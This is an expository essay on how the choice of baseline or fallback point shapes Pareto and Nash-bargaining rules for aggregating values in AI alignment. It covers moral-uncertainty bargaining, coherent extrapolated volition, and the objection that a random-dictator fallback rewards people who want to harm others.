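# The choice of baseline in Pareto comparisons for AI value aggregation

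## Pareto improvements and the outcome they are measured against

In AI alignment research, value aggregation is the problem of turning many people's preferences into one set of goals for an AI system. The problem is most serious for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, because such a system could change everyone's life at once, and people disagree about how it should. The best-known proposal is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the idea that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. But people might still disagree under those conditions, in which case the AI would need a rule for choosing among their preferences.

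One modest rule would allow the AI to make only changes that leave nobody worse off by their own preferences. If such a change also makes at least one person better off, economists call it a Pareto improvement. The rule is appealing because nobody has to weigh one person's loss against another's gain. In *Cardinal Welfarism*, the economist Moulin describes a Pareto improvement as a move by unanimous consent.

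The idea has supporters in AI safety. Davidad (2023), in *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*, argues that anyone who proposes a world-changing use of AI has an ethical duty to come as close as possible to "fair Pareto improvements for all citizens". Davidad also argues on practical grounds that engineers and governments have to work together on such a project, and that they do so better when nobody needs to hide their goals. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) still lists the same duty among the field's core problems. Others think the question is premature. *Aligned to whom?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the choice of values as a problem "we would love to have", arguing that a rush to superintelligence would kill everyone before the choice mattered.

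The Pareto rule is incomplete unless it specifies the outcome against which people count as "worse off". For example, a plan might give everyone a comfortable income and let the AI's owners keep most of the remaining wealth. Compared with human extinction, this plan makes everyone better off. Compared with a world in which the same AI's output is shared equally, it makes the owners better off and nearly everyone else worse off. Whether the plan is a Pareto improvement therefore depends on the baseline, even when the plan and people's preferences stay the same.

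### Efficient options and eligible ones

The Pareto baseline is the outcome that an option must match or beat for every person counted before the AI may consider that option. The options that pass this test make up the eligible set.

Eligibility differs from Pareto efficiency, which needs no baseline. An option is Pareto efficient if no available option is a Pareto improvement on it. This test compares the options only with each other, and it doesn't settle who gets what. Moulin points out that giving all the resources to one person is typically efficient. When people divide one good that everybody wants more of, every division that uses it all up is efficient, because giving one person more means giving another less. So an option can be efficient but ineligible if it makes someone much worse off and every alternative that would help that person would hurt someone else. An eligible option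 can also be inefficient.

If the baseline is efficient, the eligible set contains only the baseline and any options that everyone ranks equal to it, so the AI cannot make any Pareto improvement. Counting one more person can remove options from the eligible set but cannot add any. Since each person has a veto, the set could become very small when billions of people are counted.

The number of possible Pareto improvements depends a good deal on what people have preferences about. A commenter under Davidad's list raised the case of a fanatic who wants heretics to suffer. Easing one heretic's pain, with no effect on anybody else's life, is not a Pareto improvement, because it makes the world worse by the fanatic's preferences. Davidad also asks for improvement on a second measure, a "depersonalized well-being perspective", but adding a requirement doesn't remove the fanatic's objection.

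### Two jobs for one point

Bargaining theory has a closely related concept, the fallback point, which is what each party gets if bargaining fails. Bargaining theorists call it the disagreement point, and negotiators call it the BATNA, the best alternative to a negotiated agreement. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, distinguish two roles of this point. An agreement is a serious candidate only if it is at least as good as the fallback for every party. The fallback also affects which party gets the better deal, since a party with little to gain from agreement has a stronger bargaining position.

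By definition, a Pareto baseline only rules out outcomes that leave someone worse off than the baseline, without choosing among the rest. *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) uses a house sale as a running example. Aruna would sell her house for £50,000 or more, and Mohan would pay up to £70,000, so any price between those amounts leaves both better off than no sale. If they are equally patient, they will probably settle on £60,000, splitting the £20,000 gain evenly.

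Now a third person makes Aruna a fixed offer of £55,000. She will no longer accept less than that from Mohan, so the range of possible prices shrinks. But the outside offer only sets a minimum, and the price stays at £60,000 because she can't credibly threaten to leave for £55,000 when Mohan is already offering more. If the outside offer had been £65,000, Mohan would have had to match it, and the price would have risen to exactly £65,000.

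The talks might instead collapse for reasons that neither Aruna nor Mohan controls. In Muthoo's version, the housing market may suddenly pick up, after which Aruna would make £3,000 by selling to somebody else and Mohan would gain £7,000 by buying a different house. Both can count on those sums, so they are bargaining over the remaining £10,000. Splitting that evenly puts the price at £58,000. If Aruna's profit after a breakdown were £8,000 instead of £3,000, the price would be £60,500. Her fallback would improve by £5,000 and the price would rise by half of that, even though £58,000 would still have been just acceptable to her.

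Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models humans and AI systems as two parties dividing a stock of resources, and distinguishes two baselines: how each party would fare without the other, and how each would fare if bargaining failed. Bargaining guarantees only that each party does at least as well as it would if bargaining failed. Humans could do worse after failed talks than they did before AI existed, because they might lose a conflict or because AI systems might outbid them for land, energy and materials. Both parties can therefore willingly accept a peaceful, efficient agreement that leaves humans worse off than they would have been without AI.

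In the model, humans start with all the resources and a payoff of 1 − e^(−1), about 0.63. Suppose AI doubles the productivity of humans' resources, so that half of the resources now give them their old payoff. Suppose also that failed bargaining would leave them with half of that payoff. This fallback payoff is about 0.32, which they could reach with 19% of the resources. Any agreement that gives humans between 19% and 50% of the resources therefore leaves them better off than their fallback but worse off than they were at the start. The AI has a reason to sign such an agreement as long as it gains enough from human cooperation.

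Mohseni tests a hope that other people had already stated by comparison with the world before AI, namely that mutual need will keep the relationship good for humans. The paper does not claim that the world before AI is the right standard. Whether or not it is, guaranteeing that everyone prefers a deal to no deal is different from guaranteeing that nobody is worse off than before.

### Why preferences contain no zero

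In standard utility theory, people's preferences do not determine a baseline, such as the point where life goes from bad to good.

A utility function represents a person's preferences as numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains this with three holiday destinations. Someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. To find out how strong these preferences are, we can offer this person a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with some chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam. If the two are equally attractive when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's, which is 3/4 if we assign 0 to Amsterdam and 1 to Cardiff.

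But the person's choices don't require Amsterdam to have a utility of 0. We could give Amsterdam 1 and Cardiff 5, which puts Bangkok at 4, and these numbers would describe the same preferences. If u represents someone's preferences, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b. The multiplier a changes the unit and b shifts the zero, much as in converting between Celsius and Fahrenheit. So an outcome has no absolute utility, and different people's utilities have no common unit. Two travellers could give identical answers about the lotteries even if one would love to go to Cardiff and the other considers it only the least bad of three poor options.

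None of this affects the use of a baseline to filter options, because a ranking is enough to check whether each person likes an option at least as much as the baseline. Sharing the gains requires more than a ranking, because gains have to be measured from the baseline. In both cases, someone has to supply the baseline from outside the preferences, either by naming a state of the world or by adopting a rule that constructs one.

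### Nash's solution

In *The Bargaining Problem*, the mathematician John Nash (1950) considered two rational people who can cooperate in more than one way. He singled out the outcome in which they do not cooperate and gave it a utility of zero for both. This fixes b, the constant added to each person's utility function, but leaves a, the positive factor that scales it, free.

In the notation that *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) uses, a bargaining problem is a pair (d, U), where U is the set of utility combinations the parties can reach and d is the fallback point. The Nash bargaining solution is the option that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the fallback point. For two people, that means maximising

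(u1 − d1) × (u2 − d2)

among the options that leave neither person below their fallback. With more people, the product has more factors. Economists call the requirement that nobody end up below their fallback individual rationality, and *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) notes that the solution has it built in. So the single point d does both jobs here, filtering the options and sharing the gains.

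Why a product? Nash did not argue for it directly. He wrote down conditions that a reasonable solution should meet and proved that only the product meets them. His paper numbers three conditions and builds the fourth into the set-up; Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, lists all four as axioms:

- Efficiency: no available option would make both people better off than the solution does.
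- Symmetry: if swapping the two people leaves the problem unchanged, they get equal gains. Nash read this as equal bargaining skill.
- Scale invariance: rewriting someone's utility function in other units does not change which option is the solution.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some options drop out and the solution is not one of them, it remains the solution.

The proof sets the fallback at (0, 0) and rescales both people's utilities so that the option with the largest product of utilities becomes (1, 1), which scale invariance permits. No available option can then have u1 + u2 greater than 2. If one did, a lottery giving it a small chance and (1, 1) the remaining chance would have a product above 1, so (1, 1) would not be the maximum. All the options therefore fit inside a large square that lies on one side of the line u1 + u2 = 2 and stays the same when the two people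 swap places. If every point in the square were available, efficiency and symmetry would leave (1, 1) as the only possible solution. Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that (1, 1) is still the solution when only the original options are available.

Nash's example is a barter between Bill and Jack. In the best trade, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and receives a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5. The units are arbitrary, so these figures don't show that Bill got the better deal. Doubling all of Jack's numbers would leave his preferences and the selected trade unchanged.

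The product of utilities ranks outcomes the same way whatever units each person's utility is measured in, which is a large part of its appeal to anyone who has to combine the preferences of strangers. Its drawback, which Moulin explains by comparing it with the plain sum of utilities, is that the ranking depends on where each person's zero is set. The sum doesn't have this problem, but its ranking depends on the units.

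Moulin gives the example of siting a public facility on a street that runs from 0 to 1, where everyone wants it close to home. Suppose one resident lives at 0 and another at 1/2. If each person's zero utility is set at a facility one full street-length away, the product of their utilities is largest with the facility at 1/4. If zero is instead set at each person's worst site on the actual street, their preferences stay the same but the product is largest at 1/2, because the resident there has a much better worst case.

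*The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (2025) reports that critics have attacked the set-valued form of Nash's independence axiom on several grounds and have proposed weaker replacements. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt relay an old objection that the best result a party could hope for shapes that party's aspirations, so removing that result from the options might reasonably change the deal. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution takes these best results into account. As *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) defines it, it equalises the parties' gains as fractions of the most each could get, whereas the egalitarian solution maximises the smallest gain. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions can differ. For example, suppose two people share a pie, one with utility equal to her share x and the other with utility √(1 − x), and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Nash's solution gives the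 first person two thirds of the pie, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives her about 62%. All three solutions measure gains from the fallback point, so each still requires a choice of fallback point.

### The same ten units from three starting points

A small example shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Two people can divide ten units of utility in any way, so u1 + u2 = 10. Every split is efficient and has the same sum, so we can't choose among them by efficiency or total utility.

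With a fallback of (0, 0), the product is u1 × (10 − u1), which is largest at u1 = 5, so the solution is (5, 5). With a fallback of (4, 0), the product is (u1 − 4) × (10 − u1). This is 1 × 5 = 5 at the even split, 2 × 4 = 8 at (6, 4), and at most 3 × 3 = 9, at (7, 3). With a fallback of (0, 6), the product is u1 × (4 − u1), which is largest at u1 = 2, so the solution is (2, 8). In each case, each person gets their fallback plus half of what remains.

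| Fallback point | Left to share | Eligible splits | Nash solution | Is (5, 5) eligible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 10 | all | (5, 5) | yes |
| (4, 0) | 6 | u1 from 4 to 10 | (7, 3) | yes |
| (0, 6) | 4 | u1 from 0 to 4 | (2, 8) | no |

With a baseline of (4, 0), the even split (5, 5) is a Pareto improvement, but the rule selects a different outcome. The even split is not a Pareto improvement on (0, 6), because the second person would drop from 6 to 5. Somebody who thinks (5, 5) is obviously fair therefore objects to how the rule shares gains in the first case, and a different sharing rule could fix that. In the second case they object to the baseline itself, so changing the sharing rule would not help.

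The filter and the fallback can also be two separate outcomes, as in Mohseni's model. Suppose the fallback is still (4, 0), but before the two people met, the first had 4 and the second had 5. The bargain (7, 3) beats the fallback for both, but leaves the second person two units worse off than before they met. If (4, 5) is the Pareto baseline, only splits with u1 between 4 and 5 are eligible. The product rises throughout that range, so the best eligible split is (5, 5). The second person gets exactly the baseline level of 5, just as Aruna got exactly £65,000. If that person had started with 2 instead, the baseline would not have changed the outcome from (7, 3).

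Someone designing an AI's decision rule can set the baseline and the fallback separately. Parties who bargain with real power over each other cannot count on that separation, and Mohseni observes that laws protecting the weaker side only move the question to whoever enforces them. A better fallback also brings a party a better deal, so each party has a reason to shift the fallback in its own favor. Nash (1953) extended bargaining theory to threats for this reason in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*. Proposed baselines or fallbacks include the worst outcome each party could face, a lottery over dictators, a world in which nobody builds superintelligence, an AI that exists but takes no action, human extinction, people's current holdings, and an AI model as it stood before further training.

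## Bargaining between moral theories: four fallback points compared

One careful comparison of fallback points concerns a single person who is unsure which moral theory is right. For example, a donor may think it 60% likely that only humans matter morally and 40% likely that all sentient animals do, but still have to decide today where to give. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty, and they call the two probabilities the donor's credences.

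The most popular answer is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. The donor scores every option under each theory, weights the scores by their credence in that theory, and picks the option with the highest average. But this needs a common unit for the two theories' scores, which is just as hard to find as a common unit for two people's utilities. A theory with a tiny credence can also determine the decision if the stakes are enormous under that theory. Following the most likely theory avoids both problems but ignores every other theory.

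Nick Bostrom and others suggested treating the theories as delegates in a parliament, who bargain and vote on what the person should do, but they left most of the procedure unspecified. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt worked out a precise version in which the delegates bargain without voting.

### Credences as exponents

In their model, each theory in which the person has some credence becomes a bargainer with its own utility function. The chosen option is the one that maximises Nash's product with the credences as exponents:

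(u1 − d1)^p1 × (u2 − d2)^p2

where p1 and p2 are the two credences. Economists call this the asymmetric Nash solution. With equal credences it selects the same option as Nash's ordinary product, and as p1 rises the outcome moves towards what theory 1 recommends.

Because the credences are exponents, the result doesn't change if the person splits one theory into two identical copies and divides its credence between them, since x^a × x^b = x^(a+b). Following the likeliest theory lacks this useful property, because a theory can lose first place merely because someone has described it as two.

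The product also favours compromises. Suppose three options score (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1) under the two theories, and the fallback scores (0, 0). The middle option then wins for any credence in theory 1 between 0.3 and 0.7.

The model still needs a fallback point, and here the analogy with negotiation gives little help. If Aruna and Mohan fail to agree on a price, something happens to the house. There is no corresponding fact about what happens when two moral theories in one person's head fail to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore treat the fallback as a free choice, to be made so that the model gives satisfactory advice, and they suggest three candidates:

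- The anti-utopia point gives each theory the lowest utility that any available option would give it. Since different theories usually have different worst options, it may describe a combination that could never occur.
- The random dictator is a lottery in which each theory's chance of winning equals its credence, and the winner's favourite option is carried out.
- An outside point does not depend on which options are available. Examples are doing nothing, or doing whatever is best on non-moral grounds.

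In the simplest cases, the first two fallback points give the same result. Suppose two theories rank two options in opposite order, and the person may also choose between the options by lottery. By Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's Proposition 1, bargaining from the anti-utopia point then gives exactly the random dictator's lottery. Let each theory assign 1 to its favourite option and 0 to the other. A lottery that picks theory 1's favourite with probability q is worth q to theory 1 and 1 − q to theory 2. Bargaining maximises the product q^p1 × (1 − q)^p2, where p1 and p2 are the person's credences in the two theories. The product is largest when q equals p1, so each theory's favourite is chosen with a probability equal to the credence in that theory.

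### A rejected grant that changes the winner

With more options, the candidate fallback points differ. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example, Abdullah runs a grant programme that has received four applications. He is torn between two versions of utilitarianism, one that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans.

| Project | All-species theory | Humans-only theory |
|---|---|---|
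| a1: cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| a2: leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| a3: eradicating a mostly human disease, with some harm to animals | 15 | 9 |
| a4: migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Abdullah would never fund a4, because both theories prefer the cash transfers. He should presumably choose among the other three as if nobody had submitted a4. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the scores but not the winners, which are easy to work out from their table if Abdullah's credences are equal.

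When the anti-utopia point is the fallback and a4 is excluded, gains are measured from the theories' lowest scores, (10, 0). The cash transfers give the all-species theory no gain, so their product of gains is 0 × 10 = 0. The leaflets' product is 10 × 0 = 0. The disease project wins with 5 × 9 = 45, and no lottery does better.

Adding a4 lowers the all-species theory's worst score to −50, so gains are measured from (−50, 0). The cash transfers now score 60 × 10 = 600 and the disease project 65 × 9 = 585, so the cash transfers win. An application that nobody would fund has changed which project gets the money. This happens because the Nash product in effect compares percentage changes in gains. Measured from −50, switching from the cash transfers to the disease project raises the all-species theory's gain by about 8% and lowers the humans-only theory's gain by 10%.

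To fix this, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt look for each theory's worst result only among the efficient options (the Pareto frontier). The rat experiments are not on the frontier, so the fallback stays at (10, 0) and the disease project wins whether or not anyone applies to do the experiments.

A random-dictator fallback gives a third answer. It funds the leaflets or the cash transfers with equal chances, which is worth 15 to the all-species theory and 5 to the humans-only theory. The cash transfers are then ineligible, since they give the all-species theory only 10. The disease project gives that theory exactly 15, so its product of gains is zero. The solution is a lottery with a 7/9 chance of the disease project and a 2/9 chance of the leaflets, worth about 16.1 to the all-species theory and 7 to the humans-only theory. Adding a4 makes no difference, because neither theory ranks it first.

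Doing nothing is also unaffected by a4. If awarding no grant is worth 0 to both theories, the disease project beats the cash transfers by 135 to 100.

The danger of an outside point is that it can be far worse than the available options according to one theory but not the other. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt work out when this would let a theory with 1% credence determine the outcome. Suppose someone has 99% credence in a common-sense theory and 1% in a theory on which insect suffering matters more than anything else. There are two options, and each theory assigns 1 to the option it prefers and 0 to the other. With a fallback of (0, 0), the common-sense theory's preferred option is chosen with 99% probability. But if the fallback is worth less than −99 to the common-sense theory and 0 to the insect theory, their condition implies that the insect theory's preferred option is certain to be chosen.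 Measured from such a low fallback, the common-sense theory gains almost as much from one option as from the other, so even an exponent of 0.99 makes little difference.

They don't know whether realistic cases meet this condition. Still, it gives a reason to be careful with "doing nothing" as a neutral-sounding fallback. If one party regards inaction as a catastrophe and the other doesn't mind it, the first party bargains from a very weak position.

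### A share of the budget for each theory

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, propose a fourth fallback, starting from an intuition about charity. Jane is giving away her fortune and is torn between a theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and one that favours local soup kitchens. Many people feel that she should split the money in proportion to her credences, and some large philanthropic organisations do something similar. But maximising expected choiceworthiness rarely leads to a split. If Jane has 60% credence in the deworming theory, and each cause is five times as good per dollar as the other under the theory that favours it, she would give everything to deworming.

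They therefore model the theories as owners of property. Each theory has a representative who owns a share of Jane's money equal to Jane's credence in that theory and may spend it alone. The fallback is the outcome when all the representatives spend separately. Representatives can also make contracts with each other, but they will sign one only if each prefers it to separate spending. The representatives of deworming and soup kitchens have nothing to offer each other, so the money stays split.

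A case called Procreation shows why contracts matter. Jane is now equally torn between total utilitarianism, on which adding happy people makes the world better, and anti-natalism, on which creating people is wrong. She can fund a fertility charity, a contraception charity or bed nets against malaria. If f, c and m are the fractions of her money that go to each, the theories value her donations at

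CW1 = 10f − 10c + 3m

CW2 = −10f + 10c + 3m

where CW1 is utilitarianism's score and CW2 is anti-natalism's. Left alone, one representative spends half the money on fertility and the other spends half on contraception. The effects cancel out and both scores are 0, as if Jane had thrown the money away. Neither representative can improve on this alone, since a dollar for one's favourite charity is always worth more than a dollar for bed nets.

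Because the fallback is (0, 0), the Nash solution maximises CW1 × CW2. This product equals 9m² − 100(f − c)², which is largest when all the money goes to bed nets. Both scores are then 3. The credences already determine the shares, so Kaczmarek and colleagues use Nash's product without exponents.

A higher credence improves a theory's fallback here and therefore the deal it gets. If Jane had 70% credence in utilitarianism, separate spending would be worth 4 to the utilitarian representative and −4 to the anti-natalist one. The utilitarian would refuse to put all the money into bed nets, which would be worth only 3. In *Wheeling and dealing*, an informal forerunner of the joint paper, Plant (2022) anticipated that a theory with far more resources might reject a compromise and let the weaker theory offset a little of its spending. In the formal model, though, the representatives can still reach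 a partial deal. With these numbers, about 34% of the money goes to fertility and 66% to bed nets, which is worth roughly 5.4 to the utilitarian and −1.4 to the anti-natalist, so both prefer it to separate spending.

The Procreation case is a good argument for bargaining, but it does little to show that this fallback is better than the other three. With equal credences, the random dictator and doing nothing are also worth (0, 0), the anti-utopia point is worth (−10, −10), and bargaining from any of them leads to bed nets.

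The fallbacks give different results when a theory is averse to risk. Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, gives an example with 60% credence in a theory that favours global health and 40% in one that favours future generations. If x is the fraction of the money spent on health, the health theory values the split at √x and the other theory values it at 1 − x. The square root makes the health theory risk-averse, so it values a 60% chance of the whole budget the same as 36% of the budget for certain. It will therefore settle for less, and bargaining from the random dictator gives it only half the money. The same formula gives it about 43% from the anti-utopia point. If each theory owns its share, the health theory keeps 60%, because the only way to give it more is to take money from the other theory. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory should lose influence by being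 cautious.

Lloyd also objects to picking whichever fallback gives verdicts that look right. The property model at least has a rationale that doesn't depend on the particular case, in that each theory starts with a fair share and gives it up only for something it prefers. But this rationale assumes that 60% confidence in a theory should entitle it to 60% of the budget, which isn't obvious. The theory could instead get 60% of the bargaining power, which is how Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use credences.

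The proposal is also less distinctive when there is nothing to divide, because Kaczmarek and colleagues then give each representative a lottery ticket whose chance of winning equals the credence in its theory. This is the random dictator again. In their example, a flood threatens ten giraffes in one mineshaft and twenty canaries in another. Blocking the first shaft saves all the giraffes, blocking the second saves all the canaries, and blocking neither saves six giraffes and twelve canaries. One theory counts all animals equally, and the other counts a canary as a quarter of a giraffe. A fair lottery between the theories is worth 15 on the first theory and 7.5 on the second. Blocking neither shaft is worth 18 and 9, so both representatives agree to it before the lottery is drawn.

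No such agreement is possible if someone has 10% credence in a theory that requires pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two others, and 90% in a theory that forbids it. Under the lottery, the person would then have a 10% chance of having to push him. One of the three philosophers finds that plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". The three offer an alternative in which the theories bargain as if the lottery will take place, but the person then does whatever the lottery was most likely to select.

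### One decision or several

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise a problem that affects all four fallbacks. Jenny faces two unrelated choices and has equal credence in total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must either kill one person or let two die, and she must give a million dollars either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help homeless people. Utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one and strongly favours reducing extinction risk. Common-sense morality strongly opposes the killing and slightly favours helping homeless people. The scores below list utilitarianism first.

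| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Fund work on extinction risk | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Support homeless people | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

If the theories bargain over both choices together, each concedes the choice that matters less to it, so Jenny lets two die and funds the work on extinction. Measured from the anti-utopia point of (−10, −10), this option scores 19 × 19 = 361, while each theory's favourite scores zero because it leaves the other theory with no gain.

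If the theories bargain over each choice separately, each bargain has only two options, so Proposition 1 applies and Jenny tosses a coin twice. All four combinations are then equally likely, and their average value is 0 on each theory instead of 9. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds. Ideally Jenny would treat her whole life as one bargaining problem, but nobody can do that, and any smaller unit looks arbitrary. Maximising expected choiceworthiness recommends the same options whether she considers the choices separately or together, provided the choices are separable on both theories.

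Kaczmarek and colleagues answer with decisionism, the principle that a person's options are the plans she is able to decide on now. Jenny can easily decide on any of the four combinations, so the theories should bargain over both choices together. They needn't bargain over the rest of her life, because she can't decide on a complete plan for it. Lloyd would instead let the theories sign contracts about future choices. In one of his examples, two theories each get 750 if they divide the money equally on two occasions, and 1,100 if each controls the occasion it cares about more. Plant thinks the difficulty only shows that planning is complicated, which is true even for people with no moral doubts.

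Decisionism handles Jenny's case well, but it makes the right answer depend on how much someone can plan at once. It also doesn't fully define "able to decide". In the 2019 draft of their paper, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt gave small worlds as one of two reasons for tentatively ranking the bargaining approach below a version of expected choiceworthiness. In the published 2024 version, they considered it an open question which was better.

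The same issue arises for any AI that must leave everyone at least as well off as a baseline, because someone has to decide whether the test applies to each action or only to the whole package. Suppose the baseline in Jenny's case is a coin toss for each choice. Compared with the toss, letting two die leaves utilitarianism half a point worse off, and funding the work on extinction leaves common-sense morality half a point worse off, so each action fails when tested separately. Together they leave each theory 9 points better off, so the package passes.

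### When the bargainers are people

Someone who is unsure about morality can try several fallbacks and keep the one whose advice seems sensible. A group can't do this as easily, because its members disagree about which advice is sensible. People may also suffer if they lose out, whereas theories don't. Dividing resources among people raises the question of who is entitled to what. In Jane's case, her credences settled that question.

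People may also want to hurt each other. Suppose the bargainers are Ann and Ben instead of Abdullah's two theories, with Ann's utilities in the all-species column and Ben's in the humans-only column. Option a4 is now some terrible treatment of Ann, worth −50 to her. Suppose also that Ben is cruel, so a4 is worth 11 to him instead of 0, slightly more than the 10 he gets from a1. No other option gives Ben as much, so a4 is on the Pareto frontier, and the remedy that excluded the rat experiments no longer works. The table shows the Nash solution for each fallback, with Ann's utility first. It assumes that Ann and Ben have equal weight and equal shares, and that half the resources produce half the result.

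| Fallback point | a4 is worth 0 to Ben | a4 is worth 11 to Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-utopia, frontier only | (15, 9) | (10, 10) |
| Random dictator | (16.1, 7) | (10, 10) |
| Separate spending of equal shares | (16.1, 7) | (10, 10) |
| Doing nothing, worth (0, 0) | (15, 9) | (15, 9) |

Ben doesn't carry out a4 in any of these agreements. But under three of the four fallbacks, his cruelty gets him a better deal and Ann a worse one. The random dictator might be Ben, a more serious risk when the lottery covers all of humanity. If he owns half the resources, he can spend them on hurting her. Only the outside point is unaffected, because it doesn't depend on what Ben would like to do to Ann. But it protects her only if the outcome of doing nothing is tolerable for her and Ben can't make that outcome worse.

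Bluffing is also not a problem between moral theories, because the person weighing them works out their scores. Ben, however, reports his own preferences, and under those three fallbacks he gains by claiming to enjoy Ann's suffering even if he doesn't.

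## A random dictator as the fallback in coherent extrapolated volition

When the fallback is a random dictator, Ben gets a better deal because he is cruel. A version of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) that uses this fallback for all of humanity has the same problem.

### What CEV asks the AI to do

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) illustrates extrapolation with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is actually in box B, so giving him box A would do what he said without helping him. Extrapolating Fred's wishes means working out what he would want if he knew more, thought faster and were closer to the person he would like to be.

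Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the AI extrapolates the wishes of all living humans, taking into account how they would influence each other as they matured, and then acts on the extrapolated wishes they share. Yudkowsky intended CEV only as a starting point, since the extrapolated population might prefer to replace it with a different AI or a set of laws.

Some wishes will still conflict. Yudkowsky didn't want to settle these conflicts by majority vote, and suggested that a weak, confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. But he gave no formula for comparing the strength of different people's preferences, and their utilities have no common unit. Bargaining avoids this problem by letting people give up what matters less to them in return for what matters more.

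### From moral theories to people

The bargaining procedure came from work on moral uncertainty. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, gave each theory in his moral parliament delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates believe that the parliament will choose at random, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes, but the option with the most votes always wins.

Because the delegates falsely believe that a random draw will decide the outcome, a bloc with 51% of the votes can't ignore everyone else. And since no draw takes place, the person whose moral views the delegates represent never has to act on an unlucky result. In Bostrom's example, someone has 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism. The parliament would let this person live mostly selfishly, but might have them give some of their income to research on existential risks.

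Newberry and Ord (2021) developed the idea further in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. They say that "random dictator" is a poor name for their voting rule, because the delegates bargain first and may all vote for a compromise. If they can't find one, each votes for their own favourite and expects a random ballot to decide, so the random dictator is the fallback point but not necessarily the outcome.

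Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry on a website about AI alignment, applied the parliament to people instead of theories. Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, calls the result Parliamentarian CEV, or PCEV, and describes a version that works roughly as follows:

1. The AI extrapolates every living person's wishes and gives each person a delegate.
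2. The delegates negotiate over which successor AI to build. Cederborg assumes a single vote on this question, because with separate votes on separate questions the AI might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.
3. Each delegate votes, believing that the AI will draw one ballot at random and carry it out.
4. The AI counts the ballots and carries out the option with the most votes.

### Why the lottery looked fair

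The lottery gives everyone the same chance of deciding, which is an obvious kind of equality. It also gives minorities something to trade, since they can bargain with that chance. Arbital uses the example of vegans, who shouldn't need to seize control of the AI to protect animals, because few other people would care strongly about being allowed to hurt animals.

Suppose that 2% of people are vegans and that everyone else agrees on an ideal future, which is worth 1 to each of them. If a vegan decided everything, the result would be worth 0.5 to a non-vegan. Without a deal, a randomly chosen person decides, so a non-vegan expects 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.99. Non-vegans therefore do better by agreeing to protect animals, provided that this lowers the value of the future to each of them by less than 0.01. In return, the vegans give up their 2% chance of deciding everything. Under majority rule,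 the vegans would have nothing to offer, since the other 98% could win without them.

Newberry and Ord also thought that the parliament would prevent fanaticism, in which an unlikely theory dominates decisions because the stakes would be enormous if it were true. A theory's power depends on its number of delegates, so a theory on which more situations are important can't gain influence overall for that reason.

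But the limit of 0.01 in the vegan example doesn't depend on how much the vegans care, because it is their 2% chance of winning multiplied by the 0.5 that a non-vegan would lose if the vegans won. If non-vegans had more to lose, they would give up more to avoid a vegan win.

### The advantage of wanting to hurt people

Cederborg (2025) objects that a random dictator fallback gives the most bargaining power to people who want to hurt others. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* describes a man called Bill who thinks that everyone else deserves to suffer. The other delegates have to offer Bill something to stop him from voting to make them suffer. The more severe the harm he wants to cause, the more he can ask for.

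In the 2023 post, a small group of fanatics regard everyone else as heretics and want the AI to hurt them as much as possible, because they sincerely believe that heretics deserve it. But they would give up a small chance of the maximum punishment for a large chance of a lesser one. The heretics' delegates also prefer the lesser punishment to a small risk of the maximum, so nearly everyone votes for the lesser punishment.

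"Lesser" only means less bad than the worst thing a superintelligent AI could devise. Cederborg imagines the AI creating 10^15 minds for each heretic, designing them so that the heretic cares about them as much as possible, and torturing them for 10^15 subjective years. The heretics' delegates will accept even this if the maximum punishment is far worse.

Yudkowsky agreed with the objection in a note that he added to the Arbital entry in 2023, and illustrated it with much smaller numbers. Suppose that 1% of people would create a hell for everybody else, worth −100 to each victim, while the other 99% would create a future worth +1. An ordinary person then values the lottery at

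0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1 = −0.01

An outcome worth 0 is slightly better than that, so the ordinary delegates would accept a future with nothing in it for the people they represent, as long as the 1% agreed not to vote for hell. In Yudkowsky's words, the 1% could "steal the entire future".

He concluded that this was more than enough reason not to use a random dictator as the fallback. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably notice the problem, possibly including himself, wasn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

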